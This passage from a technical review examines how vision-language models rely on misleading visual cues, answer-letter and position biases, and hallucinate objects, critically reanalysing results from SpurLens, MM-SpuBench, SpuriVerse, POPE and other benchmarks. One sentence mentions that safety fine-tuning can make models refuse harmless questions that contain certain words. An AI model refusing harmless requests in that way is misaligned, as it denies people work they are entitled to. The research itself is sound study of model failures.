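Hosseini and colleagues' SpurLens method searches for such cues without human labelling. For each object, GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in pictures with it, and filters remove those that are part of the object or hard to detect. An object detector then scores every picture for every remaining cue. In COCO, the 100 highest-scoring pictures form the group with the cue, and the 100 lowest-scoring pictures form the group without it. The model being tested answers three versions of the yes/no question about each picture. SpurLens computes the gap between the two groups for every cue and keeps the largest.

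In an early version, Hosseini and colleagues tested three open models on 79 COCO objects and 15 from HardImageNet, a set of pictures whose objects have strong misleading cues. The full version adds 100 ImageNet classes and two more models. These are the COCO results, averaged over objects:

| Model | Object recognised, with cue → without | Largest gap from random grouping | Absent object reported, with cue → without |
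|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% → 80.1% | 8.7 points | 13.5% → 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% → 86.4% | Not reported | 6.8% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% → 80.0% | 8.6 points | 18.1% → 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% → 79.6% | 8.4 points | 21.8% → 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% → 67.6% | 10.6 points | 11.2% → 1.4% |

The random groupings in the third column are important for interpreting the second. Hosseini and colleagues divided the pictures at random 16 times and kept the largest gap, which was still 8 to 11 points. This is about what we would expect by chance. If a model recognises 88 percent of objects in both groups of 100, the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the largest of 16 such differences averages about 8.

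The gaps for the four older models are well above this level, so the cues seem to affect recognition, but by less than the full gaps in the table. Qwen3.5's gap of 10.5 points is about the size of the other models' random gaps. Because Qwen3.5 has no random baseline of its own, this gap is weak evidence that it needs cues to recognise objects.

The hallucination results are harder to attribute to chance, because false reports are rare and vary less between groups. Hosseini and colleagues also ran a simpler test that doesn't pick the strongest cue. For each COCO object, they took pictures that lacked it and compared those from the same broad category, such as kitchen items, with those from other categories. LLaVA-1.6 reported the absent object in 5.5 percent of the first group and 1.2 percent of the second, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 2.6 and 0.5 percent.

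Some of these errors may not come from the cue. Mustard was the strongest cue for falsely reporting a sandwich, with a gap of 67 points for LLaVA-1.6, but many of those pictures presumably show hot dogs, which some people would call sandwiches. In the recognition test, GPT-4o-mini recognised computer keyboards more often when a wrist rest was visible, also with a gap of 67 points, but a picture that shows a wrist rest probably also shows the keyboard up close.

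In a more controlled test, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the parts of the model's input that covered the object, left the rest of the picture unchanged, and asked whether the object was there. On COCO, three open models still answered "yes" for 35 to 40 percent of the pictures with the strongest cue and 15 to 16 percent of those without it. These inputs are unlike anything in training, and a person might also infer a motorcycle from a rider suspended above a road. On completely black images, Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 reported objects about 5 percent of the time, while LLaVA-1.6 never did.

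This reliance also appears outside yes/no questions. When Qwen2-VL described COCO pictures in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8 percent of pictures with the cue and 1.4 percent of pictures without it.

Hosseini and colleagues tested only finished models and don't claim to have found the cause of this reliance. A simple classifier trained on the output of Qwen2-VL's vision encoder had recognition gaps of similar size, which suggests that part of the reliance arises before the language model.

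### Nine kinds of misleading cue

*MM-SpuBench* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes nine kinds of spurious cue, including accompanying objects, backgrounds, textures, colours, lighting and viewing angles. For example, a model may fail to recognise a banana because it is green, or mistake a toy car photographed close up for a real one.

They define the underlying correlation as

$$p(z \mid x_{\text{core}}, y_{\text{core}}, c) \gg p(z \mid x_{\text{core}}, y_{\text{core}})$$

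Here $x_{\text{core}}$ and $y_{\text{core}}$ are the image and question features that matter for the answer, $c$ is the correct answer, and $z$ is an irrelevant attribute that appears in both the image and the question. The inequality holds if $z$ is much more common when the answer is $c$ than in general, given the same relevant features. Multimodal spurious bias is a model's tendency to use this correlation when it answers.

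Ye and colleagues derive the inequality by assuming that irrelevant attributes correlate strongly with the answer in images but only weakly in text. The assumption about text is doubtful for question-answering data, given how much Brown and colleagues' text-only model gained on some benchmarks.

The benchmark has 2,400 multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues selected pictures that CLIP misclassified while still ranking the right class among its more likely guesses. GPT-4V then identified the misleading attributes and wrote questions that mention them. In one picture, someone holds a boot over a bathroom sink, next to a bottle of mouthwash. The question is what the person is holding upright near the hygiene products, and the model chooses "a container for liquids" over "a footwear object".

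| Model | Background | Accompanying objects | Relative size | Colour | Viewing angle | All nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34% | 33% | 37% | 35% | 25% | 34% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53% | 55% | 36% | 47% | 37% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 79% | 81% | 56% | 62% | 64% | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 84% | 65% | 67% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-4V | 84% | 85% | 68% | 73% | 70% | 81% |

Accompanying objects are among the easiest question types for the larger models, and relative size is among the hardest. LLaVA-1.5-7B fails most questions of every type, where guessing would score 25 percent.

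These scores don't measure how much a model relies on cues, because the benchmark has no matching questions without those cues. A model may get a question about a toy car wrong because of the close-up or because it can't recognise the car at all. The benchmark's construction also affects the comparison between models, because LLaVA-1.5 uses the version of CLIP whose errors determined the choice of pictures, and GPT-4V answered questions it had written itself.

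The results provide little evidence about instruction tuning. The two LLaVA-1.5 models were trained on the same instruction mixture and use the same vision encoder, yet their scores differ by 16 points, so the choice of instruction data can't explain the difference.

### Selecting the questions that models get wrong

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from real errors instead of a list of cue types. GPT-4o answered 55,911 questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly explained by misleading cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model infers that it is raining.

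To check each explanation, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question only if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue. This left 124 original questions and 1,240 generated pictures with cues.

With only ten pictures in each group, some questions could pass this check by chance. If a cue has no effect and a model gets half the pictures right, a difference of at least 30 percentage points in the expected direction occurs about 13 percent of the time. Roughly a third of such questions would pass if the three models' results are independent. Of the 194 questions, 124 passed, so the check probably found real cues along with some false ones.

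The researchers tested 15 models on the original questions, the generated pictures and a random sample of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks:

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
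| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model scored higher than 35.0 percent on the original questions, which is worse than guessing. This is largely because the benchmark consists of questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. If two equally good models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the second also misses half of the 200 questions that the first misses, then on those 200 questions the first scores zero and the second scores 50 percent. GPT-4o therefore has the lowest score in the table. Its score is presumably above zero because its answers vary between runs.

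Other models score poorly to the extent that they make the same errors as GPT-4o. A score below chance therefore shows that many models choose the same wrong answers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in normal use. The 124 questions are about 0.2 percent of those GPT-4o answered, though the strict selection must have missed other errors of this kind.

The generated images are a fairer test of the models, because GPT-4o had not already failed on them, though they still come from questions chosen because the cue had misled at least one model. Even on these images, the best score was 50.5 percent.

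### What models learn from misleading examples

The researchers also fine-tuned two models on some of the cues and tested them on others. The test set held a fifth of the cues, or about 25 original questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Fine-tuning data | Original questions, new cues | Generated pictures, new cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
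| Original questions | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 38.2% | 79.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated pictures more than doubled accuracy on cues the model had not seen in training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* interprets this as evidence that the model learned, in general, to ignore misleading cues and look at the whole scene. On this view, the 14-point loss on ordinary questions shows how much the model normally benefits from shortcuts.

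A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to avoid the most tempting answer, which was wrong in every training example. This rule would work on new misleading questions and fail on ordinary ones, where that answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced both the gain and the loss, which fits either explanation. Testing the fine-tuned models on the cue-free versions of the same scenes would help distinguish the two, because a model that looked more carefully should do well on those too.

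The fourth row is more relevant to the cause of shortcuts. If ordinary questions quickly taught models to rely on misleading cues, fine-tuning on them should have lowered the scores in the first two columns. Qwen's scores fell slightly, but Llama-3.2-11B's rose from 41.6 to 48.8 percent on the original questions and from 39.2 to 51.4 percent on the generated pictures. The training set had fewer than 900 examples, far fewer than an instruction mixture, so these results don't rule out a slower effect.

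### Pictures that suggest the wrong answer

The previous tests require the model to use the picture, but *The Instinctive Bias* (Han, Lian and colleagues, 2024) adds pictures to questions that can be answered without them. The correct answer to one question is the Australian city of Cairns, which LLaVA gives when it receives only the text. When the question comes with a picture of the Eiffel Tower, LLaVA answers with the tower.

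Han and colleagues' benchmark, CorrelationQA, has 1,218 questions in 13 categories such as animals, colours and history. GPT-4 wrote each question with one correct answer and five related wrong ones, and an image generator drew a picture of each answer. They measured how far accuracy fell when the picture showed a wrong answer instead of the right one. A second version replaced the drawings with the answers printed as words on a white background.

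| Model | Picture of the right answer | Picture of a wrong answer | Drop with printed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63% | 61% | 11 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 67% | 62% | 14 points |
| InstructBLIP | 74% | 48% | 67 points |
| Qwen-VL | 65% | 36% | 75 points |
| GPT-4V | 89% | 57% | 27 points |

For four of the models, Han and colleagues also asked the questions without a picture. Accuracy was about the same as with a picture of the right answer, so the misleading pictures caused most of the drop. The effect was strongest for things that are easy to draw. On questions about colours, GPT-4V was right 89 percent of the time with a picture of the right answer and 15 percent with a picture of a wrong one. On history questions, its accuracy fell by only 12 points.

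LLaVA-1.5 hardly reacted to the pictures, and it gained little even when the right answer was printed in the image. Its small performance drop is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that ignored every picture would have no drop. Hardly reacting to pictures would be a fault on a task that requires them.

Han and colleagues credit LLaVA's training on OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, whose questions often need outside knowledge. If they are right, instruction data taught LLaVA to rely less on the picture and more on the question. They didn't retrain LLaVA without those two datasets, and the other models differ from it in much more than their instruction data.

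### Saying "yes" to whatever the question mentions

A question about an object can itself suggest that the object is present. POPE tests for this with yes/no questions. According to *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), the usual benchmark uses 500 COCO pictures with at least three labelled objects each, and asks about three present and three absent objects per picture. It has random, popular and adversarial versions. In the popular version, the absent objects are the most common ones in the dataset.

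All three versions use the same pictures and the same questions about present objects, so any difference in a model's score between versions comes from the choice of absent objects.

Half the correct answers are "yes", so an unbiased model should say "yes" about half the time. Let $h$ be the share of present objects for which a model says "yes", and $f$ the share of absent ones. Then

$$\text{share of "yes" answers} = \frac{h+f}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{h+(1-f)}{2}$$

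On the random version, Li and colleagues found that the original LLaVA answered "yes" 95 percent of the time and was 54 percent accurate, which gives $h = 0.99$ and $f = 0.91$. It reported nearly every present object but also about nine out of ten absent ones, so its answers depended little on the picture.

This extreme habit has disappeared from later models. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17, and the average share of "yes" answers ranged from 40 to 58 percent. Twelve of the 17 said "yes" less than half the time. The table gives the number of false reports among the 1,500 questions about absent objects:

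| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 11 | 49 | 78 | 40% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 68 | 112 | 44% |
| Ovis2-8B | 22 | 74 | 132 | 46% |
| LLaVA-1.6, built on Vicuna | 60 | 144 | 254 | 49% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 107 | 319 | 506 | 58% |

Every model falsely reports common objects more often than random ones, and objects that usually accompany those in the picture more often still. LLaVA-1.6 says "yes" almost exactly half the time overall, yet it reports an absent object four times as often in the adversarial version as in the random one. A model can therefore rely on shortcuts even when its share of "yes" answers is balanced.

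Errors in COCO's labels explain part of this pattern. Neuhaus and Hein checked all the pictures and found that 9.3 percent of the objects listed as present were absent, and another 13.8 percent were unclear. Among the objects listed as absent, 1.7 percent were present and 4.3 percent were unclear, with most of the unclear cases in the adversarial version. With the corrected labels, Ovis2-8B's false reports rose from 22 to 45 on the random version and fell from an average of 103 to about 94 on the other two, which narrowed the difference between versions but did not eliminate it.

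The wrong labels had also rewarded models for answering "yes". InternVL2.5-26B, which answers "yes" 54 percent of the time, had the best overall score on the original labels but ranked tenth on the corrected ones.

POPE shows that models have these habits after training. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause, because it compares a model before and after fine-tuning on RefCOCO and two related datasets. With the usual loss, fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on POPE's "popular" split. This could be because RefCOCO's instructions never name an absent object.

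However, the fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model answered "yes" more often, and training on one narrow task can weaken a model's other abilities. Fine-tuning on the same data raised POPE accuracy when the loss included an additional term that supervises how the model represents individual parts of the image. The effect of a dataset therefore depends on the training objective as well as its contents.

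Safety fine-tuning can also make a model's refusals depend on single words, so that it refuses harmless questions containing them.

### Blank and mismatched medical images

Removing the image is the most direct way to find out whether a model uses it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested this with 400 medical questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks. They asked each question with its real image, with a plain grey one, and with an image from another question.

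The study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical fine-tuning. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on text-only medical questions and the other on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions with images.

| Version | Real image | Grey image | Mismatched image | Answers changed by a mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical fine-tuning | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
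| Trained on text | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 46.2% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

All three versions keep more than three quarters of their accuracy without the right image. Some of this remaining accuracy comes from guessing among a few options and some from medical knowledge, so shortcuts don't account for all of it.

Zafar and colleagues conclude that training on images improved accuracy while making the model depend less on the image. The evidence that it depends less on the image is mixed. A mismatched image lowered accuracy by 12.7 points in the untrained version and by 10.0 points in the version trained on images. With 400 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of changed answers fell from 48.2 to 39.8 percent, and this drop is less likely to be due to chance.

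An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, though. If the question is whether the liver is normal, two different scans may both support "yes". Zafar and colleagues also found that the models described visual details in about 70 percent of their responses, and that in more than half of those cases a mismatched image would not have changed the answer. They call these descriptions hallucinated, but the same problem applies, and some may have been accurate.

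Their most striking and least certain result comes from PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. The version trained on text scored 56 percent with the right images and 65 percent with the wrong ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from 21 points in favour of the wrong images to 5 points in favour of the right ones. The interval includes zero for all three versions, so 100 questions are too few to tell whether the right images helped or harmed.

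The PMC-VQA results are more informative about the effect of training, because one version of the model was trained on that dataset. With this training, accuracy rose from 50 to 57 percent on questions with real images, from 29 to 48 percent with grey images and from 25 to 44 percent with mismatched images. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy with grey images stayed the same or fell. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned regularities in PMC-VQA's questions and answers that help even without the image.

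This before-and-after comparison suggests that training can teach a shortcut based on wording, but the training was reinforcement learning applied after Qwen's instruction tuning. The best evidence for supervised fine-tuning is still Brown and colleagues' experiment, in which most of the gain from fine-tuning on questions modelled on VSI-Bench didn't depend on the videos. Those questions closely imitated the test, so a broad training mixture such as LLaVA-1.5's may have a much weaker effect.

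## Sources of the same biases outside instruction tuning

Vicuna, CLIP or the design of the attention layers could also produce the position bias and spurious correlations that Yang, Liu and Wei trace to the instruction data. To attribute a bias to the instruction data, a researcher has to rule out that the model already had it before instruction tuning and that the network's design would produce it whatever the data.

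### Letter preferences in text-only models

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested twenty language models on text questions. The twenty include the two Vicuna models on which LLaVA-1.5 is built. For several of the models, they moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter and measured accuracy:

| Model | Original test | All A | All B | All C | All D |
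|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.0% | 59.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 44.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

The gap between a model's best and worst letter ranges from 13 to 31 points, so models can have strong option bias without any visual instruction tuning.

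Moving the answers changes their letter and their place together. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, they shuffled the labels, so that the options might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter then appears in every place, and a preference for a place can't favour any letter. In the other, they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, which leaves only a preference for a place. The "spread" in the table is the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters or places of the correct answers. The results are for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions:

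| Labels | MMLU spread | MMLU accuracy | ARC spread | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 5.5 points | 67.2% | 3.3 points | 84.3% |
| Shuffled | 5.1 points | 63.9% | 3.7 points | 80.3% |
| None | 1.0 points | 66.7% | 0.6 points | 84.9% |

Shuffling hardly changed the spread, while removing the labels nearly eliminated it, so most of this model's option bias comes from the letters. Without labels, the model also doesn't have to match an option to its letter, which could account for part of the improvement.

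Position bias varied much more between models. Without labels, Vicuna-7B showed little bias, but Vicuna-33B and Llama-30B still clearly preferred certain positions. In the larger Llama 2 models, removing the labels slightly increased the spread on MMLU and ARC, perhaps because letter bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out.

Vicuna is therefore a plausible source of LLaVA-1.5's letter bias. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues reversed the labels, LLaVA-1.5-13B still preferred the letter "A", as we would expect if the preference came from a base model with letter bias. But a model can also lose or change its preferences during fine-tuning. Falcon-40B did best when the correct answers were at C, while its instruction-tuned version did best when they were at D and lost 13 points when they were at A. This evidence comes from tuning on text rather than visual instruction tuning.

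Zheng and colleagues considered whether the preferences come from letter frequencies in the models' original training data. They found no consistent pattern among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data, and Xue and colleagues later found much the same after fine-tuning. Zheng's team suggests that the data interacts with model size and training settings. Changing the prompt can also change a preference without further training. Llama-30B chose "C" too rarely when given only the question, but too often when the prompt began with five solved examples.

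### Misleading cues in the vision encoder

CLIP learns from web images and their captions, where cars appear in streets and cows in fields, much as in COCO. CLIP could therefore learn to rely on backgrounds and accompanying objects before anyone connects it to a language model.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models of the same type as CLIP. These models classify a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of short descriptions, such as "a photo of a sedan car". The researchers used three tests:

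- ImageNet measures general recognition.
- CelebA asks whether a person's hair is blonde, with gender as the misleading cue.
- UrbanCars asks whether a car is an urban or a country type, with two misleading cues, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow.

The table shows how closely the ranking of models by size, or by amount of training data, matches their ranking on each test. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For CelebA and UrbanCars, the measure is worst-group accuracy.

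| Property | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models recognised more, but they were no better on the worst group when two cues were misleading. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but on UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. They suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps when the context fits the car. Size correlated more strongly with accuracy when both cues matched the right answer (0.52) than when both matched the wrong one (0.16).

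The quality of the training data also seems to matter, though its effect is harder to isolate. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about two billion examples averaged 78.7 percent on UrbanCars' worst group, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the models trained on the two sets were also of different kinds. Two other datasets, one filtered and one unfiltered, come from the same pool of web images. Models trained on each averaged 62.0 percent on UrbanCars, but on CelebA those trained on the filtered set averaged 81.1 percent, compared with 52.7 percent for the unfiltered set.

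Models trained on OpenAI's original CLIP data, including LLaVA's encoder, averaged 48.7 percent on UrbanCars' worst group, slightly below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. This suggests that the encoder relies heavily on such cues, but a model that tended to call every car urban would also do badly on some groups.

These results don't transfer directly to LLaVA, which discards CLIP's text encoder and uses a separate vector for each square of the picture. The image encoder's reliance on context could still affect the language model in at least two ways. CLIP's attention layers mix information between squares, so the vectors for a car may also contain information about the street. If the encoder represents a small or unusual object poorly, the language model has to rely mostly on the surroundings.

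In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) give examples in which changing an object's size or background shifted the encoder's label probabilities and the full model's next-token scores together. They conclude that the full model inherits its sensitivity to these changes from the encoder. The examples are consistent with that conclusion, but making an object harder to see would affect both sets of scores even if the language model added a bias of its own.

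They also trained simple classifiers on LLaVA-1.5's image vectors before and after the projector. Accuracy fell from 44.2 to 3.2 percent at identifying one of 90 objects, and from 82.6 to 11.7 percent at identifying one of eight arrow directions. They interpret this as a loss of visual information. But LLaVA-1.5 recognises most objects in COCO photographs, so the projector can't have removed nearly all of that information. It may have put the information into a form that simple classifiers can't use.

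The encoder is a likely source of some reliance on context. Hosseini and colleagues found that a classifier on Qwen2-VL's encoder had recognition gaps similar to those of the full model. But Hu and colleagues found that commonly paired objects clustered little in CLIP's output and much more after the projector. Neither comparison shows how much a finished model would still rely on context if it had a better encoder.

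### Distance between the image and the question

The language model's design can make it give more weight to some parts of an image than to others. This bias is different from a preference for certain positions in the list of options.

In an attention layer, each token collects information from earlier tokens. The weight it gives an earlier token depends on how well its own query vector matches that token's key vector. Vicuna uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position in the sequence. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. One pair contributes

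$$|q|\,|k|\cos(\phi + n\theta)$$

to the match. Here $q$ and $k$ are the pair's parts of the query and the key, $\phi$ is the angle between them before rotation, $n$ is the distance between the two tokens, and $\theta$ is the rotation speed.

Suppose a query and a key point in the same direction before rotation, and each consists of three equally long pairs of coordinates that rotate at 1, 0.1 and 0.01 radians per token. The average of the three cosines is 1 at distance zero, 0.85 at one token, 0.23 at ten and 0.19 at a hundred. As distance grows, the pairs rotate by increasingly different angles, and their contributions partly cancel. The match only tends to weaken with distance, because the decline isn't smooth and a model can learn queries and keys that match best at a distance other than zero.

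The tendency to favor nearby tokens suits text, where nearby words are usually more relevant. But LLaVA-1.5 places its 576 image tokens before the question, row by row. The top left corner is therefore 575 tokens farther from the question than the bottom right corner, although it is just as likely to contain the answer.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, tested the effect of numbering by training two LLaVA-style models, one with the usual numbering of image vectors and one with the numbering reversed. They pasted objects at different places in a template and asked each model whether the object was there. The usual model was right more often when the object was low in the picture, and the reversed model when it was high. Because the pasted object was always present, the test measures only how often each model answers "yes".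 Even so, reversing the numbering alone moved the weak region from the top to the bottom, which is good evidence that the network's design caused the weakness.

To fix this, they numbered the image vectors in square rings from the edge of the picture to its centre, so the whole picture spans 12 positions instead of 576. They also changed the attention pattern so that vectors near the centre can attend to those further out. A model trained this way on LLaVA-1.5's data beat the baseline on POPE by 5.5 points on COCO pictures, 7.9 on A-OKVQA pictures and 6.7 on GQA pictures.

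These gains are probably overstated, because Xing and colleagues took the baseline scores from another paper. That baseline is 83.3 percent accurate on COCO's random questions and 79.0 percent on the adversarial ones. Hu and colleagues reported POPE scores of 87.3 and 84.2 for an ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same two sets of questions. The model with the new numbering has accuracies of 88.0 and 85.7 percent, and F1 scores, which account for both missed objects and false reports, of 86.7 and 84.4. Most of the improvement disappears whether Hu and colleagues reported accuracy or F1.

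Other models don't have the same weak region. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Bias to Balance*, arranged nine pictures in a three-by-three grid and asked whether any of them matched a caption. They repeated each question with the matching picture in every cell. The table shows the accuracy of two versions of LLaVA-1.6 by the row and column of that picture, with the cells numbered row by row:

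| Row | Built on Mistral: left, middle, right | Built on Llama3: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 75.7%, 77.8%, 71.7% | 68.9%, 77.6%, 70.9% |
| Middle | 71.0%, 65.9%, 68.4% | 58.5%, 69.8%, 62.5% |
| Bottom | 65.9%, 72.4%, 68.8% | 55.2%, 63.9%, 57.2% |

Both models did best in the top row, which is furthest from the question. If rotary encoding simply weakened links between distant tokens, the bottom row should have been best. Qwen2.5-VL-7B varied much less, between 80.0 and 84.2 percent. The image vectors entering the language model matched the caption about equally well in every cell, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that the variation arises inside the language model.

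They first attributed the differences between grid cells to unequal position numbers, so they gave all the image vectors the same one. The Llama3 model's average accuracy rose from 65.0 to 96.4 percent without retraining, and the differences almost vanished. However, the matching picture was always in the grid, so the right answer was always "yes". A model that had become more likely to say "yes" to any question would improve in the same way.

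A later version of the paper, from February 2026, attributes the bias to causal attention, the rule that a token can use only earlier tokens. Image vectors near the top of the picture are therefore processed without information from the rest of it. The new remedy adds some of the average image vector to each image vector and leaves the position numbers unchanged. Trained this way, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 87.0 percent on POPE's COCO questions, compared with 86.9 percent for the ring numbering, so distance is not the only possible explanation for the gains. But causal attention alone doesn't explain why the top row was best, since its vectors have access to the smallest part of the picture.

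Fan and colleagues found another pattern, with higher accuracy near the edges than in the centre. On arrow directions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 18.0 percent near the edges and 15.3 percent in the centre, while guessing would score 12.5 percent. The gap was larger for Llama-3.2-11B, at 35.9 against 27.2 percent. Adding more varied pictures to the tuning data helped little, and they conclude that the design is at fault. But they also say that the added data was probably too small to cover the variations, so the experiment doesn't rule out the data as a cause.

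None of these experiments reordered the answer options. Rotary encoding also applies to the option list, where the last option is closest to where the model gives its answer. Weaker attention to distant tokens would therefore favour the last option, but the LLaVA models that Ma and colleagues tested did best when the correct option was first.

### Separate key vectors for text and images

A model that gives too much weight to text may rely on its language prior when it should use the picture. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Text Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that this preference for text comes from the attention mechanism and not just from unbalanced data. The language model learned its queries and keys from text. If image tokens have keys unlike those of text tokens, they may match the queries less well and receive less attention.

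To test this, they collected keys from several layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared groups of keys using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two groups have the same distribution. The discrepancy averaged 0.408 between image and text keys, compared with 0.012 between two random halves of the image keys and 0.053 between two halves of the text keys.

The gap exists but varies greatly by layer. In LLaVA it was 0.80 to 1.05 in the earliest layers and 0.20 to 0.30 in the last ones. In Qwen's last layers it was at most 0.015, smaller than the difference between the two halves of the text keys, although a second measure still showed a gap there. Zheng and colleagues attribute LLaVA's larger gap to its simple linear projector, but LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers, and LLaVA differs from Qwen in many other ways.

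Image keys that differ from text keys don't necessarily receive less attention. For a query of (1, 3), a text key of (3, 0) gives a dot product of 3, while an image key of (0, 3) gives 9, so the image key matches better even though it is far from the text key. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure queries, attention weights or answers, so their results can't show that the gap between image and text keys makes a model favour text. Some models also rely too much on images, as Qwen-VL did when Han and colleagues gave it misleading drawings.

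The evidence also can't rule out the instruction-tuning data as the cause. Both models had already been tuned, and in LLaVA-1.5 tuning changes the weights that produce the keys. Measuring the keys before and after tuning, or after tuning on different data, would show whether the gap depends on the tuning data.

### When one more option changes the answer

Ma and colleagues have stronger evidence that a bias can operate inside the language model. They looked for cases where a model could tell, for example, left from right in a set of pictures, but failed once "behind" was added as a third option. Each case combines a model, a set of pictures, the true direction, one wrong option and one added option. They kept only the 55 cases in which the model was always right with two options, in either order, and its accuracy fell by at least 80 points with three. These cases came from seven of the nine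 models.

They then changed the options in other ways, with these average results:

| Options | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct direction and one wrong direction | 100% |
| The same two and the added direction | 2.2% |
| The same two and "quartz", "violin" or "lantern" | 83.3% |
| Correct direction and the added direction only | 16.3% |

Accuracy fell by 97.8 points when the added option was another direction and by 16.7 points when it was an irrelevant word. Most of the drop remained with only two options (last row), so having three isn't the main problem. When the models chose wrongly among three directions, they chose the added one 97.7 percent of the time.

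Because Ma and colleagues selected these cases for their large drops, the 97.8-point drop doesn't measure the effect's usual size. The contrast with irrelevant words is more informative, though irrelevant words may be easier to reject because they don't answer the question.

Even when the models answered incorrectly, their internal vectors still contained information about where the objects were. A simple classifier, trained on examples the models had answered correctly, recovered the true direction from the last token's vector in 99.8 percent of the cases they got wrong. With blank pictures, the classifier was right 13.7 percent of the time, so it must have used information from the image. These results do not show that the models used this information when choosing an answer.

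To test what affected the choice, Ma and colleagues copied the last token's internal vector from a two-option question into the matching three-option question. This restored the correct answer when done at layers from about 60 percent of the way through the network onward. Copying in the other direction made correct answers wrong. In the small model InternVL2-1B, setting 100 of the 896 numbers in the added word's vector to zero at an early layer raised accuracy on the selected failures from zero to more than 80 percent. These interventions changed only the language model's internal state, so they show that the language model contributes directly to the error.

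Training small additions to the language model, with the encoder and projector frozen, also repaired much of the failure. The training pictures all showed the same two objects, a ring and a pyramid, in different arrangements. Every direction and letter was the preferred answer exactly as often as the rejected one, so favouring one could not reduce the loss. On the 55 cases, robust accuracy rose from 2.2 to 91.7 percent with three options and stayed near 100 percent with two. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same correct answers worked about as well for six of the seven models.

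On all six picture sets, including those outside the selected cases, average robust accuracy with four options rose from 27.8 to 62.1 percent. The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs, ranging from 3 to 20 points on one such set.

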